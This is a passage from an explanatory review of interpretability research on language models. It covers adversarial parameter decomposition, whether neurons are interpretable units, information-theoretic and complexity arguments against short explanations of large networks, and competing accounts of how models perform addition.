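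Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that transcoders leave the network's weights unexplained. A transcoder computes its output using different arithmetic from the layer it imitates, and because it is wider, it can compute things the layer could not. Understanding the transcoder therefore doesn't tell us which of the network's weights perform the computation, or how to change them. Transcoders also have a problem called feature splitting, in which a transcoder given more units tends to replace one broad unit with several narrow ones. In the extreme, it could assign a separate unit to every training example.

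### Pieces that read and write

Bushnaq and colleagues divide the weights themselves, using a method called adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD, with the V taken from "adVersarial" because an earlier method was already called APD). A layer's weights form a matrix W, which turns an input vector x into an output vector Wx. The method starts from the fact that any matrix is a sum of rank-one matrices, each written uvᵀ, where u and v are vectors. A rank-one matrix outputs u scaled by how much of v is in the input. In that sense, it reads along one direction and writes along another.

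There are many ways to divide the same matrix. Take the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3). Both of these formulas give exactly its output for an input (x1, x2):

Division A: 2(x1 + x2)·(1, 1) + (x1 − x2)·(1, −1)

Division B: x1·(3, 1) + x2·(1, 3)

Suppose the layer receives only the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1). Under division A, each input needs only one piece. For (1, 1), for example, the difference x1 − x2 is 0, so the second piece writes nothing. Under division B, each input needs both pieces. If the layer instead received only (1, 0) and (0, 1), division B would need fewer pieces per input. The weights are the same for both sets of inputs, so they can't determine which division is better on their own. Parameter decomposition therefore also uses the model's behaviour on real text.

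The method had two earlier versions, both published in 2025. In attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), each part was as large as the whole set of weights, which took too much memory for anything but toy networks. Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) instead used rank-one pieces, called subcomponents, and tested them by removing them at random. VPD keeps the subcomponents but tests them more stringently. Subcomponents from different matrices can be grouped into larger parameter components, but Bushnaq and colleagues found most individual subcomponents interpretable and rarely used the groups. A matrix can also have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so the method can represent overlapping mechanisms, as superposition would require.

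### The four requirements

Training starts from arbitrary pieces and adjusts their u and v vectors to meet four requirements.

The pieces must add up to the original weights, together with a remainder for whatever they leave out. The remainder is kept small during training and treated as never needed. Any selection of pieces is therefore a possible setting of the weights in the original architecture, whereas a transcoder has a different architecture.

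The division must also be minimal, meaning that each input needs as few pieces as possible. To determine which pieces an input needs, Bushnaq and colleagues train a second network alongside them. It takes the model's activations as input and gives each piece, at each position in the text, a causal importance g between 0 and 1. A value of 1 means that removing the piece would change the model's output, and a value of 0 means that the piece can be wholly or partly removed without changing it. Training penalises importance, so a piece keeps a high value only if the model needs it. Going by its published dimensions, the second network's eight layers hold about 400 million weights, six times as many as the whole model it was used to explain. It does none of the model's predicting, but nobody yet has a readable account of how it determines which pieces are in use.

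Mechanistic faithfulness is the requirement that sets this method apart. The model's output has to survive the removal of the unneeded pieces in any combination, including partial removal. Each piece is multiplied by a number m:

m = g + (1 − g)·r

where r can be anything from 0 to 1. A piece with g = 1 always has m = 1 and stays in full. A piece with g = 0 has m = r, so it may stay, go, or run at half strength. Suppose that on some input two pieces push the output in opposite directions by equal amounts. Removing both changes nothing, but removing either one alone does, so under this rule both count as needed.

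With thousands of pieces, there are too many combinations of r to try them all, so SPD picked the values at random. VPD also uses an adversary, an optimiser that searches for the values of r that do the most damage. It uses the same kind of gradient calculation that trains a network, but to increase the loss instead of reducing it. The pieces and their importances are then adjusted to withstand the adversary. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained without the adversary and applied it afterwards, it could find removals that left the model worse than random guessing.

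Each piece must also be simple, since otherwise a researcher could call the whole network a single part. Requiring pieces to be rank-one limits their complexity, but not enough. Bushnaq and colleagues noticed single pieces doing two unrelated jobs, one when the input pointed along v and the other when it pointed the opposite way. To discourage this, they added a penalty of roughly n·log₂(1 + n) for a piece needed n times in a batch of text, which grows slightly faster than n. A piece needed 500 times adds about 4,484 to the penalty, while two pieces needed 250 times each add about 3,986 together, so the penalty favors splitting a piece that has two jobs. The penalty is a stand-in for simplicity, and they say they have no principled general measure of how simple a piece's computation is.

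### A lookup table that passes the easier test

A more obvious test, removing all the unneeded pieces together and checking that the output stays the same, is too easy to pass. Bushnaq and colleagues explain why with a counterexample.

For every text x in the training set, we can invent a separate piece whose numbers are chosen so that a network consisting of that piece alone gives the same output on x as the original model. We declare the piece needed on x and on nothing else. We then add one more piece, equal to the original weights minus all the invented pieces, and declare it never needed.

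These pieces add up to the original weights. Each input needs exactly one piece, and every output on the training set stays correct when the other pieces are removed. But the division is a lookup table with one row per text, so it wouldn't work on a new text, and its inventor didn't have to look inside the model to make it.

An unsound division fails as soon as some of the supposedly unneeded pieces stay on. If the piece for one text runs on another, it adds unrelated numbers that ruin the output. A sound division still works with the extra pieces on, so researchers can build up an explanation gradually. If one set of pieces explains a model's behaviour on one text and another set explains it on a second text, the two sets together should still give the right output on both.

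The same requirement should prevent feature splitting, and in this experiment it did. Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the number in their main run, and the model still used between about 6,500 and 7,000 of them. The transcoders they trained for comparison used nearly all of their units.

A test can also be too strict. If superposition is real, circuits that an input doesn't use still add a little noise to the result. Suppose there are 100 unused circuits, each adding either 0.01 or −0.01 at random. Most of this noise cancels, so the total is typically about 0.1 in size. An adversary that removed the negative ones would leave a total of about 0.5, and the circuits would look important although the model wasn't using them. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore measure robustness by making the adversary choose one set of values for a whole batch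 of texts, so that it can't tailor them to the noise in a single text. They haven't settled how much robustness a good explanation needs.

### A language model in ten thousand pieces

They divided a four-layer transformer with 67 million weights, trained on a large mixed collection of text. They left out the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back, leaving 24 matrices with about 28 million weights. Of the 38,912 pieces available, 9,972 were used. On average, 205 of those, or 2.1%, were needed at each position in a text.

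How well the pieces reproduce the model depends on which ones stay on. The last column below shows what share of its original training run the model needed to reach the same loss as the pieces.

| Pieces left on | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed pieces in full, others at random strength | 2.84 | 27% |
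| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The 205 pieces per position are those with importance above 0, so by themselves they do only as well as the model did 12% of the way through its training. The alternatives have done no better where anyone has measured them this way. Bushnaq and colleagues cite a sparse autoencoder with 16 million units that replaced just one layer of GPT-4 and lowered its performance to the equivalent of 10% of the way through training.

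The results against the adversary are harder to interpret. The measure here is the divergence between the model's probabilities and those of its altered version, which is 0 when they agree. The adversary raises it to 0.83 with 20 steps of search, 3.8 with 80, 25.3 with 160 and 40.2 with 320. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens equal probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. Some combinations of pieces labelled unneeded therefore have a large effect on the model's output. Noise can't easily explain all of this, because the adversary had to use the same values across 128 texts. Bushnaq and colleagues think a much more robust division is possible, and say it is unclear whether this one is robust enough for explanations of single texts to add up to an explanation of the model.

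Many of the pieces have recognisable functions. One piece in an attention layer responds to forms of "to be" and similar verbs, and another piece responds to "it". Together they detect phrases such as "it is". Other pieces handle more general behaviour. Most language models have a head that attends mainly to the previous token, and interpretability researchers usually treat that head as a unit. In this model, a single pair of pieces produced much of that behaviour in several heads. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed one piece of the pair, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in all of those heads.

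To see how pieces combine, they traced why the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 as the next word after "The princess lost". They searched for the smallest set of pieces that would keep this prediction likely even against an adversary, and the search returned 150. Two routes through these pieces matter most. One carries the information that the princess is female from "princess" to the next position, and the other detects the verb "lost" and makes a pronoun more likely. Removing one particular piece on the first route from the full model changes its top prediction to "his".

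They then repeated the search without the adversary, requiring only that the prediction survive when all the other pieces were removed together. Six pieces were enough. These formed the core of the same two routes, and on their own gave "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than the full model does. But when an adversary chose which of the other pieces to switch back on, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005, because the six pieces can't suppress the parts of the model that make other words more likely. Even the set of 150 wasn't complete, since an adversary could lower the probability of "her" to 0.443.

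Bushnaq and colleagues think this problem affects a large share of earlier work on circuits, which usually removes everything outside the circuit at once. Huang and colleagues prune their D-RASP programs in a similar way, so the criticism may apply to those programs too. A short program could match a network's answers on every test and still leave out much of what the network does to reach them.

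### What the graphs leave out

The traces of the princess sentence are attribution graphs, in which an arrow between two pieces shows how strongly one influenced the other on a particular text. To find an arrow's strength, the method calculates how much the later piece's activation would change if the earlier piece's activation changed slightly, and multiplies the result by the size of the earlier piece's activation.

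Bushnaq and colleagues concede that such a graph does not yet explain the computation, because nobody can work out the model's output from the graph alone. In the exclusive-or network, for example, the graph for the input (1, 1) would have an arrow of strength 1 from x1 to h2, and the graph for (0, 0) would have none. Both graphs follow from the formula h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), but neither contains it. An explanation would have to state how pieces combine at each neuron, which Bushnaq and colleagues have only begun to study. They also concede that the method searches for a short list of the weights used on each input, which need not give a short account of what those weights compute.

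Being able to edit a program is one sign of understanding it, so they also edited the model by hand. They found six pieces that are active mainly on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". In one piece, they replaced the vector it writes, u, with a vector that raises the score of the letter "o". The edited model tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces, ":o", while its predictions after other colons changed much less. Replacing the colon's entry in a table wouldn't have achieved this, since colons are common outside emoticons.

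For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues fine-tuned the same matrix in the ordinary way, training a small correction to its weights on examples. With 10 examples, fine-tuning disturbed the surrounding text less than the hand edit did but disturbed unrelated text more. With 947 examples, it disturbed both less. They chose emoticons because a few pieces seemed to deal with nothing else, and they call the example "cherry picked". The comparison is slightly more favorable to the hand edit than it looks, because the fine-tuning examples were places where the chosen piece was needed, and finding them relied on the decomposition. Where such examples are easy to collect by other means, fine-tuning is still the better tool.

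### Larger models

A model with 67 million weights is tiny by current standards, but dividing it required training a helper network several times its size. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) keeps all four requirements but reduces the computation by looking only for the parts that process a chosen set of texts. This may be enough for someone interested in a single behaviour, although it gives up the aim of listing all the model's parts.

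Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, argue that computation is not the only difficulty, because VPD learns mostly from the model's final output, which in a deep model is many layers away from the matrix being divided. They compared methods on single matrices from larger models, using a test in which a language model is given four examples where a piece is active and one where it isn't, and has to pick the odd one out. On a matrix from Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion weights, VPD scored 0.20, the same as random guessing. Bushnaq and colleagues had found VPD's pieces about as coherent as transcoder units on their own small model.

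Cao and colleagues' method scored 0.62. It ties each piece of the weights to one unit of something like a sparse autoencoder, so that the two switch on together, and trains the pieces to reproduce the output of their own matrix. They have applied it to single matrices in models of up to eight billion weights. But the method drops the requirements that the pieces add up to the weights and that they survive removal in any combination, because these had mixed or harmful effects in their tests. They also show that a transcoder is a special case of their approach. The method therefore works at a larger scale, but it partly returns to fitting a second model and lacks the test that rules out lookup tables.

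Others have looked for meaning in much smaller parts. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied when removing a single weight changes a model's predictions. They had a language model write a short description of those cases and test it on new text. In transformers trained to have few nonzero weights, 12 to 31% of the weights had a description that passed this test. The share was lower in ordinary transformers.

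Complete decomposition used to be the main goal of Anthropic's interpretability team, but Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that over the past year the team has moved towards work likely to help with AI safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason Lindsey gives is a growing need to investigate actual cases of unwanted behaviour in models.

### The claim that neurons were the right parts all along

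If neurons were meaningful, nobody would have to search for parts, because an MLP layer's output matrix already divides into one rank-one piece per neuron. Each piece multiplies its neuron's activation by that neuron's outgoing weights. The pieces add up to the matrix exactly, and since no one fitted them to anything, they can't be a lookup table created by a researcher's method.

Nick Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, argued for this view in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* in October 2026. He had earlier helped to establish the opposite view. In 2019 he and Chris Olah found a circuit in the image network InceptionV1 in which information about cars seemed to spread into a set of neurons for dogs. They published it as the first example of superposition, assuming that later neurons would recover the car information from the combination. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that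 combination, and he knows of no other published circuit with the right shape for superposition.

Losing an example doesn't refute the hypothesis, but Cammarata also ran an experiment. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had seemed interpretable. He retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with later architectural improvements designed to help deep layers learn. In the new version, he finds 99 to 100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret. If a shortage of neurons had forced the original network to mix unrelated concepts, the new one should have mixed them too. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small ones had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, while the large ones had separate neurons for particular cars.

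He explains most apparent mixtures in language models as the result of a neuron's job growing outwards during training, like a branch. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would call the neuron polysemantic.

Neurons in current models can have negative as well as positive activations, and Cammarata counts the two signs, or "poles", separately. In a preliminary audit of the open model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job and another 7% have two related ones, while 2 to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023 a project he had started at OpenAI put the share of interpretable neurons in an older model at about 1.7%. Better tools, newer models and differences in how a job is defined may all have contributed to the change. Cammarata says the figure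 depends on how weak an activation can be and still need explaining, and on what counts as one thing.

He reports similar results in models with up to trillions of weights, such as Kimi K3, but leaves the details to a companion paper. That paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), studies a single model with 35 billion weights, so for now the claim about the largest models rests on the essay. The paper's measurements are more precise than the audit's. When Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero for each token, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron they examined. Given only the description, a language model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also imitate the neuron's strong activations well enough to repair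 73% of the repairable damage done by removing the neuron. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

Setting all the weak activations to zero at once is the easier kind of test that Bushnaq and colleagues warn about. It shows that the strong activations are nearly sufficient, but not that the weak ones do nothing, since some of the weak ones may cancel each other out.

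Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron by what it adds rather than by what activates it. Its outgoing weights are fixed, so each time it fires it adds the same vector or its opposite, in a larger or smaller amount. In an open model from Meta, one neuron fires when a text calls for the name of John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and also when it calls for the name of the Gospel writer John. This neuron is a mixture if judged by what activates it, but what it adds has one job in both cases, making the word "John" more likely.

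Shone and Dunlap, both at Anthropic, found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs mostly kept their meaning, which addresses the worry that each layer might use its own code. They also found that the many neurons involved in recalling a fact usually represent concepts related to it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they found that neurons chosen without any training detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons chosen this way could also steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods.

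These findings weaken one argument for second models. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) weakened another by showing that circuits made of neurons can be as small as circuits made of sparse autoencoder units. Superposition is still possible, since a network with clean neurons might represent further concepts by combinations of them. Only MLP layers have neurons, so a neuron-based method needs some other unit for the attention layers, while VPD divides both kinds of layer.

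The two approaches seem to disagree where they overlap. The MLP in the second layer of Bushnaq and colleagues' model has 3,072 neurons, but their method describes it with only 462 pieces in use, so most of those pieces can't be single neurons. The neurons there may work in groups, or the method, which reproduces the model imperfectly, may have missed some of what they do. Nobody has yet compared the two analyses on the same model.

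### How many neurons one prediction needs

Some of the evidence against using neurons as the units of explanation comes from older networks. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared neurons in AlexNet, an image network from 2012, with its principal components, which are the directions along which its activations vary most. The principal components gave more complete explanations that were also easier to understand. Cammarata could reply that AlexNet predates the improvements that cleaned up InceptionV1, though nobody has shown that those improvements would also clean up AlexNet.

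testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, welcomes the Goodfire results but sets them against the original reasons for studying networks' mechanisms, which included anticipating harmful behaviour in situations nobody had tried. A neuron's description comes from texts on which researchers have seen it fire. If the neuron has a further job that none of those texts calls for, the description will leave it out, however accurate it is on similar texts.

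The most detailed reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), takes the 2.9% rise in loss from Tigges and colleagues as a fixed limit and measures how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to stay within it. In the Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, which fits the idea that larger models are cleaner. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed for each token rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rises with size in the other three families of ordinary models.

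The figure of 92.2% also depends on which neurons one counts. The model that Tigges and colleagues tested uses only a few of its blocks of neurons for each token, plus one block that is always on, which they left untouched. inneratom-ai finds that, with this block included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under their rule, rather than 7.8%. In two other models of this design, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how the model assigns tokens to blocks, but inneratom-ai hasn't checked whether this is true of the model that Tigges and colleagues tested.

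None of these counts contradicts Cammarata's claim about single neurons, which inneratom-ai plans to test separately. A prediction could depend on hundreds of thousands of neurons even if each had one clear job. At ten words per neuron, describing everything the largest Gemma 3 model needs for one token would take nearly three million words. Researchers can explain one feature of one prediction with far fewer parts, as with the 150 pieces behind "her", but that example came from a small model and covered only one word.

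## The view that large networks have no short explanation

Larger models need more neurons for each prediction, even when it is clear what each neuron does. This doesn't surprise some researchers, who think a network that does something complicated well must contain a lot of detail, and that any explanation short enough to read will leave most of it out.

### The recipe and the trained network

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that a network for recognising objects can be defined in fewer than 100 lines of code, which students learn to understand. Training then produces millions of weights, and nobody can say how the network tells a cat from a dog except by pointing to those weights.

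Lillicrap and Kording compare tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has such a list for Go. Each rule in a Go book helps a little, but any small set of them leaves out others that still matter a lot. Lillicrap and Kording expect recognising images and using language to be more like Go, because so much of the world consists of particular facts. For example, an adult knows that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns often hold them, and none of this follows from a general principle.

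They therefore recommend explaining a network by its architecture, loss, learning rule and the source of its data. All except the data fit into a few pages, and they help researchers build new networks, whereas the weights are of little use beyond the task they already perform.

This kind of explanation covers a whole family of networks, so it can't account for differences within the family. For example, Huang and colleagues' ten networks for interleaved majorities shared one recipe, but only two yielded a program. Someone who wants to know what a particular network does still has to look inside it.

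Lillicrap and Kording allow that someone may yet find a compact language for describing trained networks. They suggest that a programmer could use such a language to write a strong image recogniser directly, without training. Nobody has come close, and even the digit-reading networks that GPT-6 Astra wrote were far worse than a trained one.

### How many bits a network can hold

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) make a similar argument based on size in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay for AI Frontiers. They note that the weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while an explanation a person can keep in mind is about a paragraph long. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they argue, the model itself could probably be far smaller.

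But the size of a weight file is a poor measure of the information in it, because many different sets of weights can give the same function, as in the rescaled exclusive-or network. A stricter version of the argument depends on how much of the information in the weights cannot be compressed.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured memorisation by training networks on text with no patterns to learn. Each text was a string of 64 tokens, each chosen at random from 2,048 (2¹¹) options, so a token carried 11 bits of information and a text carried 704. They then calculated how many bits it would take to write down each text using the trained network. A token to which the network gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits. If the network gives the correct token a probability of 1/2, for example, that token takes 1 bit instead of 11, so the network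 has memorised 10 bits.

Researchers trained networks of the GPT-2 design, most with between 100,000 and 20 million weights, on increasingly large sets of random texts. The number of bits the networks memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 per weight. Storing each weight with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 memorised bits per weight.

These figures give a minimum length for an exact explanation. Suppose someone writes an explanation from which a reader can work out all the network's probabilities. The reader could then use it in place of the network to decode the random texts. But no code can, on average, express random texts in fewer bits than they contain, so the explanation has to supply every bit that the network saved:

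length of the explanation ≥ number of bits memorised

One of the networks had 6.86 million weights and memorised about 25 million bits. An exact explanation of it would take at least 3.1 megabytes, or about 1,570 pages of 2,000 characters. The weights fill 13.7 megabytes, so the explanation could be at most about four times shorter than the weights. At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights could hold 3.6 gigabytes, or 1.8 million pages.

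That is how much such a model could hold if its training text were random. On ordinary web text, Morris and colleagues found that networks memorised individual passages until they were nearly full. With more text, they memorised less of it and relied more on general patterns. Estimates of capacity per weight also vary. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports 0.78 bits for a different family of transformers, using random labels, and *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports at least 2 bits for one set of small add-on weights attached to a language model. Even at 0.78 bits per weight, 8 billion weights could hold about 390,000 pages.

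*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) argues that the facts a language model stores are incompressible, but its skills are not. For example, the year a university was founded can't be worked out from anything else, and specifying it takes about 9 bits even when it is known to lie between 1500 and 2025. Li wrote 1,400 questions, many about obscure facts of this kind, and tested open models of known size on them. Scores rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of weights.

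On Li's questions, new models did not do detectably better than old ones of the same size. On standard tests, by contrast, a small new model can match a much larger old one, and other researchers had estimated that capability per weight doubles about every 3.5 months. In models that use only some of their blocks of neurons for each token, the total number of weights predicted scores better than the number in use, which makes sense if many facts sit in blocks that most inputs never reach. This evidence about what the weights contain is indirect, but it fits the information argument well.

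Developers have for years made models smaller while preserving skills, so a short explanation of those skills is not ruled out. This counts against part of Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument, which treated the idea that a model could be made far smaller as a sign that something had gone wrong.

### A short program with a long table

An optimist can accept the information argument and reply that only part of the description has to be short. A phone book app may contain millions of numbers, but a programmer can understand the app without reading them. In the same way, a description of a network could consist of a program and a table, with a total length of

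length of the program + length of the table

The total would still run to gigabytes, but people would only need to understand the program.

A network that adds two whole numbers from 0 to 999 might get 2% of the sums wrong. There are a million pairs of numbers, and each sum takes 11 bits to write down, so a complete table of the network's answers takes about 1.4 megabytes. A two-part description has one line for the rule "add the numbers" and a table of 20,000 exceptions. Each exception needs about 20 bits to identify the pair and 11 for the wrong answer, so the exceptions take about 78 kilobytes. The two-part description is 18 times shorter than the full table, and it also states the rule that gives 98% of the network's answers.

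But every network already comes in two parts, a program and a table. For microgpt, the program is Karpathy's Python code and the table is the weights. This division doesn't explain the network, because each output depends on the whole table and no single entry means anything. In a useful division, each input would use only a few entries, and changing an entry would change an answer without changing the program. The invented Paris neuron meets both conditions. Real weights may not, since attempts to edit memorised text out of a language model have sometimes damaged its arithmetic too.

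The reply also has a drawback, even if the two parts can be separated. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that much of a model's complexity goes into cases where no simple rule gives the right answer, and that these cases are often the dangerous ones. A two-part description puts them in the table, so someone who reads only the program for the adding network will believe that it adds correctly, even though it gets 20,000 sums wrong.

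### Solutions that happen to work

The two-part reply assumes that something short remains once the facts are taken out. Stephen Wolfram doubts this in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024). He studied learning systems simple enough to draw. One is a grid of black and white cells, where each cell uses one of two rules to compute its colour from three cells in the row above. Wolfram trains the system by changing the rule at one random cell at a time and keeping each change unless the result gets worse.

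Wolfram set the search the goal of producing a pattern that lasts exactly 50 rows. It succeeded repeatedly, each time with a different and usually complicated arrangement. A person can solve the problem by putting the second rule in a single well-chosen cell, but the search normally misses this solution. Wolfram compares the result to a wall built from whatever stones were lying around, where the only explanation for the pattern of the stones is that they fitted.

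Wolfram bases this view on an idea he calls computational irreducibility, which is that the only way to find out what some processes will do is to run every step. He thinks that training picks out such processes because they are so common, and that forcing it to find understandable ones would make it much less powerful. He allows for a "loophole", since irreducible systems always contain pockets with simpler behaviour, but he isn't sure that people will learn anything they want to know from those pockets.

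His pictures show that training can find a tangled solution where a simple one exists. He infers that the tangled solution is irreducible because it looks complicated, but the pictures don't establish this. The 50-row task also has only one input, so training on it doesn't favour a method that would work on other inputs. However, he found similarly tangled solutions when he trained grids on many examples of a function.

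Results from transformers are mixed. The networks that learned to find the most frequent letter all gave the same short program, unlike Wolfram's grids. In grokking, a network apparently memorises its examples for a long time, then suddenly starts to get new ones right. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that estimates of the network's description length typically fall when this happens. Training can evidently replace a long solution with a shorter one, but researchers have mostly seen this on small, tidy tasks.

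### Short explanations that are hard to find

Even when a short explanation exists, finding it may take too long. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proved this for several kinds of circuit in networks made only of MLP layers.

One problem that Adolfi and colleagues studied is finding a small set of neurons that gives the same output as the whole network on one particular input. A network with n neurons has 2ⁿ possible sets, so checking them all is impractical for all but very small networks. They showed that the problem is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network. The problem remains hard even if the network is shallow, or if the set only has to be nearly the smallest. If the set has to match the network on all possible inputs,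 the problem belongs to a class that computer scientists believe is harder still.

Other searches are easy. An algorithm can quickly find neurons that respond to one given set of inputs and not to another, which may partly explain why work on single neurons has moved faster than work on circuits. It can also find what Adolfi and colleagues call a quasi-minimal circuit, for example by removing neurons one at a time until the output changes and then putting the last one back. The remaining circuit gives the original output and contains at least one neuron it can't do without, but it may also contain thousands it doesn't need.

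Common methods of finding circuits work much like this. Adolfi and colleagues think this explains why the methods' results so often look convincing on the test examples but fail on others. Hendrycks and Hiscott give examples. In 2021 researchers saw a clear pattern in the sentences that most activated one neuron of BERT, an early language model, but the pattern vanished when they switched datasets. In 2023 a team at DeepMind spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-weight model that handled one task, and those parts did worse when the task's format changed slightly.

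Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that researchers should study models from the top down, through patterns across many neurons, as meteorologists study weather without following every molecule. Their argument from the field's record is weaker now than it was in May 2025, because the decompiled transformers, the adversarial decomposition and the return to neurons all came later. But the newer methods have produced complete programs only for small networks, and nobody has yet used them to explain most of what a large network does.

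The complexity results are about the worst case. If P ≠ NP, no fast method can find the smallest circuit in every network. But programs called SAT solvers routinely handle large instances of another NP-hard problem, and Adolfi and colleagues suggest adapting them for some circuit searches. They write that their findings "should not paralyze efforts" to interpret networks. A readable explanation also doesn't have to be the smallest one.

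### How language models add

Arithmetic is a good test of these arguments because the rule for addition is short and needs almost no facts. If a language model adds by a short program, the sceptics are wrong about at least one skill. If its method is long even for addition, separating out the facts won't be enough to make models easy to explain.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four language models, mainly Meta's Llama3-8B. They gave it prompts such as "226 − 68 =", in which every number is a single token. To find which components mattered, they replaced each component's output with its output from another prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how the probabilities of the two answers changed. They then tested the circuit they had found by replacing everything outside it with average values, and it accounted for 96% of the model's performance.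 In this circuit, a few attention heads bring the numbers and the operator to the last position, where the MLP layers in the second half of the model produce the answer. About 200 neurons in each of these 16 layers, or 3,200 in total, are enough for each operation.

Most of these neurons follow a narrow rule. One becomes active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and makes the numbers in that range more likely. Others respond to even numbers, or to a particular remainder. No single neuron determines the answer, but several together can. Suppose one neuron promotes results from 150 to 180, a second promotes results ending in 8, and a third promotes results that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158, 168 and 178 fit the first two patterns, and of those only 158 fits the third.

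Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", and their automatic procedure assigned 91% of the important neurons to at least one kind of rule. Accuracy on the prompts to which a rule applied averaged 95%. When they silenced all the neurons for that kind of rule, it fell by 29% on average, and by less on other prompts. They conclude that the models neither memorise sums nor use a real algorithm. Their circuit passed only the easier kind of test, which has no adversary, so it may be incomplete.

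Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe something much more like an algorithm. They examined how three models of similar size, two of which Nikankin and colleagues had also studied, add numbers from 0 to 99. The models seemed to represent a number by its overall size and its position on several dials. On a dial with ten marks, 27 is at 7 and 35 is at 5. Adding the two angles gives 12 marks, which is one full turn plus 2, and 2 is the last digit of 62. A dial with 100 marks gives the rest, but its marks are so close together that a small error could turn 62 into 61, and the ten-mark dial corrects such errors.

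A network can add angles without measuring them, by using the identity

cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b

Kantamneni and Tegmark found that in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, MLP layers 14 to 18 build the dials for a + b, and later layers use them to produce the answer. At some layers, a description of the dials with nine adjustable numbers fitted the activations better than a standard statistical summary with 27 dimensions.

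In 2025 Anthropic researchers traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One route through the model estimated the sum, and another computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Combining the two gave 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had done the sum, it described adding the units, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. That account is behaviourally faithful, since it leads to 95, but it isn't mechanistically faithful, because the trace showed a different method. The tracing relied on a second model similar to a transcoder, so its details deserve some caution, but it is still a reason not to accept a model's own account of its method as an explanation.

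These findings conflict less than their titles suggest. Take a neuron that reads the ten-mark dial for a sum s:

ReLU(cos(2π(s − 5)/10) − 0.9)

If s ends in 5, the cosine is 1 and the neuron's activation is 0.1. If s ends in 4 or 6, the cosine is about 0.81, the total is negative and the activation is 0. For every other digit the cosine is lower, so the activation is also 0. Nikankin and colleagues would class this neuron as a heuristic for sums ending in 5, Kantamneni and Tegmark would say that it reads a dial, and both descriptions would be right. Neurons that respond to a range of results could similarly be reading a slower dial or the overall size. Zhou and colleagues, in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024), also found a division between approximate size and remainders, like the two routes in Claude.

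The disagreement is about how the model computes the dials for a + b. If the middle layers combine the dials for a and b by one formula that works for every pair of numbers, the model contains a short program for addition. If they use many neurons, each right for only some pairs, the model is using only heuristics. Finding the dials for a + b doesn't show which method the model uses, because both would produce them. Nikankin and colleagues consider the trigonometric structure a partial view, and they can point to the models' mistakes, which a correct general formula wouldn't make.

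Neither answer fully supports the sceptics. At ten words per neuron, a complete list of the heuristics for one operation would be about 32,000 words long. That is far longer than the rule taught in schools, but it is the length of a short book rather than a million pages, and many entries would be variations on a few kinds of rule. A procedure in a language model may be something between a short program and an incompressible table, which people could read with some patience.

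### What would count against explanatory optimism

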